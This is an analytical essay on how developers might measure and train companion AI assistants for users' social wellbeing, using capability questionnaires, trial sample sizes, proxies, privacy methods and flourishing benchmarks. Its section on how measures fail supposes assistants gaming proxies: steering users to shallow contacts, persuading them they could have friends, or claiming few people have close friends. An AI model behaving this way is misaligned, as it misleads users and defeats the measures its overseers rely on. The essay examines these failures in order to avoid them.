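One woman answered the question as the designers intended. She reported that she could have a lot of love, friendship and support, then added, "but I'm afraid I'm a bit picky and choosy." Her capability was greater than her functioning because she preferred it that way. A man didn't understand why the question said "can" and wondered whether it meant that he was worthy of love. He ended up reporting how much love, friendship and support he had. If the solitary Mara read the question as he did, she would report little love and friendship,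 and her answer would look the same as that of the Mara nobody invites.

People who understand the word "can" correctly may also mean different things by it. Al-Janabi and colleagues use Nussbaum's distinction between internal capability, which is what a person's own abilities allow her to do, and combined capability, which also requires the right outside conditions. If the Mara whom the book group excluded is excellent company, she has the internal capability for friendship, but she lacks the combined capability until she meets people who want her there. She could have either in mind when she responds to "I can have". Some people in the study also thought about their future potential, which makes their capability look greater than it is now.

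A later study, *Do capability and functioning differ?* (Al-Janabi, 2017), compared capability and functioning using answers from 943 relatives of people who had had meningitis. About a third of those who answered in full reported more capability than functioning in at least one area of life, but only 8% of respondents did so for attachment. Perhaps few people choose to have less friendship than they could, or perhaps people find it hard to imagine having more than they do.

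People in impaired health were about three times as likely as people in full health to report this gap in attachment (11.4% against 3.5%), which would be surprising if the gap were always a sign of free choice. Al-Janabi suggests that people in poor health may be thinking of what they used to do, or of what they could do if circumstances changed. The survey didn't ask for reasons, so someone who reports that she could have more friends than she has may be like the solitary Mara, who could have them tomorrow, or like the man whose illness keeps him at home, who could have them if he were well.

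Answers about capability may also adapt. In the think-aloud study, a 77-year-old man who had to sit down every half hour reported no problems with walking because he was comparing himself with other people his age. The researchers found such lowered standards in answers about health but not about capability, though few participants were in poor health. In *An investigation of the construct validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure*, a survey of 418 UK adults, scores differed between health and socio-economic groups as the researchers expected, but not between more and less deprived areas. This may be because a neighbourhood average is too crude to matter much to an individual, but it could also be because people in poor areas have come to expect less.

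Wording can make this worse. *Appendix 9 ICEpop CAPability measure for Older people quality-of-life questionnaire* contains the version for older people, in which the top answer is "I can have all the love and friendship that I want." If Mara wants none, she can tick it even if she has nobody. The general adult version leaves out "that I want", so it suits this purpose better.

Answers to capability questions are also somewhat noisy. In *Test–Retest Reliability of Capability Measurement in the UK General Population*, Al-Janabi, Flynn and colleagues (2014) surveyed people twice, two weeks apart. People's answers about their capabilities were moderately consistent, but less so than their answers about their health. A company would need to average over many people before trusting a small change in the scores.

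More concrete questions would probably help. Al-Janabi and colleagues are more optimistic about asking whether someone can walk to the shops than about asking abstract questions. A company could ask, "If you wanted to eat with someone this Saturday, whom could you ask?" and "When did someone last invite you to something you could have gone to?" The solitary Mara would mention her neighbour in both answers, while the excluded Mara might mention nobody. Lubben's questions about whom one could call on are already a little like this, since people can count a friend they have never had to ask for help.

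### An empowerment measure that leaves out deprivation

Sharma and colleagues' study of disempowerment in conversations with Claude uses a standard different from all of these. They consider a person disempowered in her situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her values, or her actions don't fit those values. A prisoner can be empowered in this sense if he understands his situation and his judgements and actions fit his values.

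They state that lacking what one values doesn't count as disempowerment. Their example is someone who values deep and lasting friendships and puts effort into them, but finds them hard to keep up because other people live far away or have other priorities. She is empowered by their definition because she sees her situation clearly and acts on her values.

The Mara who would gladly see friends is in much the same position. She knows she has no friends in the town, wants some, and would accept an invitation. If an assistant kept her from accepting one, it would disempower her. But if nobody ever invited her, she could spend every evening for a year with an assistant that replied like A and remain fully empowered. Her lack of company, the reason anyone was worried about her, doesn't affect whether she is empowered.

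The definition also doesn't settle the case of the Mara who gave up on people. Under it, she is disempowered if her judgement that friends aren't worth the trouble is untrue to her values. But Sharma and colleagues hold that each person must discover her values for herself, and Mara may sincerely report discovering that she doesn't value friendship. Someone would then have to decide whether years of rebuffs had changed her values or only kept her from recognising them.

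The narrow definition makes sense because the researchers wanted to know what conversations with Claude do to people, and Claude isn't responsible for how far away someone's friends live. If every friendless user had counted as disempowered, the results would have been mostly about users' lives. The definition still covers some gradual harms. The researchers note that small distortions can add up until people's circumstances don't fit what they value. This would happen if Mara valued being a good sister and the assistant's company led her to neglect that role.

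The definition is therefore a good limit on what an assistant may do to people but a poor welfare target, because a company could fully meet it while many of its users had nobody to talk to except the assistant.

### How many people a test needs

To use any of these measures, a company could randomly give people one of two versions of an assistant and compare their answers some months later. The number of people it needs depends on how small a difference it wants to detect. For a simple comparison of two averages, the number in each group is about

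n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions don't differ, and the 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power). For a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, the company needs about 1,570 people in each group, or 3,140 in all.

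A difference of 0.1 is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person with the better version would be doing better about 53% of the time. But Zhao and colleagues found an effect of about this size on loneliness for two weeks without AI, and a small average change could matter a lot across millions of users.

Academic researchers would struggle to run such a test often. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 people, but split them among five versions, with about 400 people each. A simple comparison of two versions could reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 standard deviations or more. The researchers got more precise estimates by pooling versions and adjusting for people's answers at the start. If people's first and last answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first answers cuts the number of people needed to detect a difference of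 0.1 standard deviations from 1,570 per group to about 800.

About 11% of participants in that trial didn't finish. At the same rate, a company would have to start with about 1,760 people per version to end up with 1,570. To learn how a version affects isolated people in particular, it would need 1,570 of them. If one user in 17 is isolated, as in an earlier example, the company would have to give each version to about 27,000 randomly chosen people, or find the isolated ones first. A company with hundreds of millions of users could do either, as long as enough of them agreed to answer the questions.

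No company could test single replies this way. Suppose two versions differ by 0.1 standard deviations after a month, in which each user receives 300 replies that all contribute equally. Changing one reply would then change the result by about 0.0003 standard deviations. The number of people needed grows with the square of the precision, so a trial of that one change would need about 141 million people in each group. Training on ratings requires judgements on thousands of pairs of replies, each of which takes a rater seconds. The harm may also come from a pattern of replies, such as an invitation every night for months, in which case no single reply would have a measurable effect.

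### Release tests, learned proxies and limits on conduct

The simplest way to use such a measure is to test whole versions of an assistant before release. A company could train several versions by its usual methods, give each to a random group of users for six months, and release the one that left people best off. It could also use the measure only as a check, and release the version people liked best as long as users were no less likely than before to have someone to call on. To rule out a decline of 0.1 standard deviations when there is really no change, it would again need about 1,570 people per group.

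A release test can't teach an assistant what to write, and six months is a long time for companies that often release new models sooner. A company that tests many versions may also pick one that only looks better by chance. If it compared 20 new versions with the old one and none was better, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one looked significantly better, assuming the results were independent. The company should repeat the test on the winner before relying on the result.

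A learned proxy would be faster. The company could train a model to predict from a conversation how many people the user will be able to call on in three months, then score replies by those predictions, much as a reward model does. But the predictions would easily end up based on signs of a good social life rather than causes of one. People who mention their sisters are more likely to have a sister to call on, so an assistant trained on the predictions might learn to bring up sisters, even with a man whose sister has just died.

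To avoid this, the company would have to vary the assistant's behaviour at random. Suppose that some versions offer help with messages to family and friends in one relevant conversation in ten, others never do, and users of the versions that offer help end up with more people to call on. The company could then reward such offers directly. But it would have tested only the change from no offers to offers in one relevant conversation in ten. Strong optimisation might push the assistant to make the offer every time, which nobody has tested and most people would find very annoying.

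A developer can limit an assistant's conduct without scoring how each reply affects someone's life. The developer might decide that the assistant shouldn't claim to miss people or invite them back unasked, train it on examples that follow the rule, and later run a trial to see whether the rule helped. Gabriel compares rights to side-constraints, which restrict what an agent may do in pursuit of a goal, however much good breaking them would do. He warns that if a system learns mainly by maximising something, it may be hard to guarantee that it respects them. A developer would therefore still need to check how the trained assistant behaves.

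Shi (2026), in *Relational Co-Adaptation in Emotionally Supportive AI*, proposes "bounded alignment", in which an assistant would support people well enough to be useful but keep clear limits that leave room for human relationships. It might acknowledge what it can't provide, let users control the pace, or be unavailable at certain hours.

The last of these seems a mistake for people like Mara. Shi also explains that people turn to AI late at night because everyone else is asleep, and that suggestions to contact friends feel empty to people who came because they lack friends. Closing the assistant at eleven would take away Mara's company when she had the least chance of finding any other, whereas a rule against unrequested invitations would not change her evening.

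These methods can work together. The limits cover behaviour that developers have reason to distrust in advance, proxies help them choose what else to encourage, and release tests show whether users are better off. Only the tests measure what happens to people, so a company that skipped them could be wrong about its limits and proxies for years.

### How a measure could go wrong once it counts

Gabriel notes that optimising for even a nearly correct objective can have disastrous results. Each questionnaire could fail in a different way.

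Loneliness scores depend partly on what people compare their relationships with, as *The Role of Comparisons in Judgments of Loneliness* argues. An assistant trained to lower those scores might learn to tell Mara that hardly anyone her age has close friends. This could comfort her, and could even be true, but it wouldn't bring any new people into her life.

An assistant trained to raise Lubben scores could encourage shallow contact. A man who scores 10 and hears from one friend a month would score 13 if the assistant got him to exchange greetings with five. He would no longer count as isolated, though he would have nobody new to call on for help. An assistant trained to raise scores on a capability questionnaire could simply persuade people that they could have friends whenever they liked. The recluse would be no worse off for believing this, but Mara, who is excluded, might stop looking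 for places where she could make friends.

Several measures together are harder to game than one. If users become less lonely but still have the same number of people they could call on, the developer should suspect that they have adapted to their situation or that the assistant is keeping them company. If users have more social contact but nobody gains a confidant, the added contact may be no more than greetings. A developer could also keep one measure, such as interviews with a few hundred users, out of training and see whether it improves along with the rest.

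Companies could also skew the results, even without meaning to. They might choose the scale that makes a product look best, survey users just after a pleasant conversation, or leave out people who quit. An outside body could prevent much of this by setting the questions, the timing and the rules for handling dropouts before a test begins.

### Privacy

If a company asks Mara whom she could call on, it learns something she may have told nobody else. It also learns about her sister, who never agreed to take part. A business could use the same information to find people who would pay for a more affectionate companion.

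ONS found that young people wanted to answer questions about loneliness where nobody could see or overhear them, and thinks the same may be true of other ages. It also recommends ending such surveys on a neutral subject. These are reasons not to have the assistant ask the questions during a late-night chat, where Mara might also give the answer she thought it wanted. A short form outside the chat, which she could refuse without losing anything, would be better.

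ONS warns that its questions are for surveys and not for diagnosing individuals. Release tests stay within this limit because they need only group averages. An independent research body could collect the answers and give the company only those averages. A proxy that predicts each user's isolation from her messages goes beyond the limit because it assesses individuals, even if they never fill in a form.

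People could also use a coin to keep their answers private. When asked whether they have anyone to call on, they would toss the coin where no one else could see it. If it landed heads, they would answer truthfully. If it landed tails, they would toss again to pick yes or no at random. No individual answer would reveal much, but the company could still estimate the average. Since this method halves any measured difference between two groups, the test would need at least four times as many people. That seems acceptable for a company with millions of users.

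These measures also miss people who decline to answer. Al-Janabi and colleagues sent 600 invitations for their think-aloud study and got 51 replies, disproportionately from women, people over 45 and people in better-off areas. If isolated people are less likely to answer, a test could show that an assistant is good for everyone who responded but leave out the people the test was meant to protect.

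### Proposals and benchmarks for flourishing

Some researchers want to go further and make human flourishing the goal of alignment. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), from several universities and from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, propose a programme they call "positive alignment". Their paper, *Positive Alignment*, argues that most current work tries to stop AI from behaving badly, which can leave a system that is safe without being good for anyone. They would add positive aims drawn from research on flourishing, which covers health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships.

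To avoid paternalism, they want users and communities to decide for themselves what a system should aim at, and they distinguish guidance a person has agreed to from goals others set for her. This would work well for the friendless Mara, who could ask for help meeting people and have the assistant hold her to it. But the Mara who gave up on people would presumably choose peaceful evenings as her goal. Letting her set the goal brings back the problem of adaptive preferences unless she can first find out what else is open to her.

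*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) starts from the worry that AI can become very good at satisfying wants it helped create. Ruan would judge systems by what they add to people's lasting capabilities, compared with what would have happened without them. By this standard, an assistant that made Mara want its company, then provided it every night, might have added nothing, while one that helped her keep her relationship with her sister would have added something even if she barely noticed.

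On this theory, some goods also have critical thresholds, below which more of another good can't make up for the shortage. Ruan deliberately offers no equations and leaves open where the thresholds lie. A company couldn't train on the theory yet, but could use it as a guide to measuring what people can do, whether the change lasts, and what they would have had otherwise.

Benchmarks are more developed, but they test what assistants write, not how it affects the people who read it. Elizabeth Hilliard and colleagues published the Flourishing AI Benchmark in 2025. It has 1,229 questions on seven areas of life, including close relationships, and AI models grade the answers. The best of 28 assistants scored 72 out of 100. The researchers combine the seven area scores using a geometric mean, the seventh root of their product, to keep high scores in some areas from making up for a low score in another.

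A geometric mean penalizes a low score less severely than a threshold does. If an assistant scores 90 in six areas and 30 in relationships, its ordinary average is 81 and its geometric mean is 77. A company could still advertise a score of 77, but the assistant would fail a rule requiring at least 50 in every area.

A benchmark could compare Replies A and B in seconds, which makes it useful in training. The AI judge scores only the text, though. It might be right to score B higher as a general policy, but the score wouldn't show whether Mara's sister is kind or whether Mara sent the message. Shi suggests measuring "relational capacity" alongside engagement and satisfaction, for example whether long-term users take part more or less in human relationships and how well they tolerate other people's demands. Researchers would have to follow people for months to measure this, but the results would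 be much closer to what matters in Mara's case.

### Whose list, and how much of it

Each of these measures depends on some view of what is good for people. A company that counts how many confidants its users have has decided that confidants matter, and a woman who has always liked solitude may object that she wasn't consulted. Her objection is stronger against a company than against a government, because users can't vote out the people who chose the measures.

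The designers of ICECAP-A partly answered this by asking the public what mattered to them instead of starting from a philosopher's list. *The Relative Impacts of Disease on Health Status and Capability Wellbeing* notes that this is closer to Sen's preference for lists that suit a particular context than to Nussbaum's fixed one. But the people they asked were all in Britain. When researchers adapted the questionnaire for China, they replaced "love/friendship" with "kindness", according to *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases*. Lacking kindness is quite different from lacking love or friendship, so even a translated list needs checking with the people it will be used to assess.

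Training on preferences isn't neutral either. A company that trains on approval assumes that what people click is good for them, usually without telling anyone. It is therefore better to compare training targets by how much each one imposes.

A target that sets a minimum imposes less on users than one that calls for as much as possible. Gabriel contrasts maximising with "satisficing", which requires only that people have enough of certain goods, and adds that this may also reduce the dangers of strong optimisation. Suppose a company counts how many people each user could call on. If it maximises the total, an assistant that finds two extra friends for each of 500 sociable people, 1,000 friends in all, scores higher than one that finds a first friend for each of 100 people who have none. An assistant trained to maximise the total would also keep pushing Mara towards new acquaintances after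 she had as many as she wanted. If the company aims only for everyone to have at least one person to call on, the second assistant scores higher, and there is no need to push Mara or the sociable people to make more friends.

Even a minimum imposes a standard on people. The solitary Mara falls below a minimum of actual contact, and an assistant trained to raise her above it would pester her. She already meets a minimum of capability, but the man at home and the Mara whom the book group excluded don't. The capability minimum respects people more, but questionnaires measure it less well.

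A developer can partly make up for measurement errors by asking little of people who seem to fall below the minimum. If the assistant only mentions the befriending line once and offers to help with a message, a user whose capability was misjudged has to read just one unwanted sentence. The developer would need much better measurement to justify doing more than that against her wishes.
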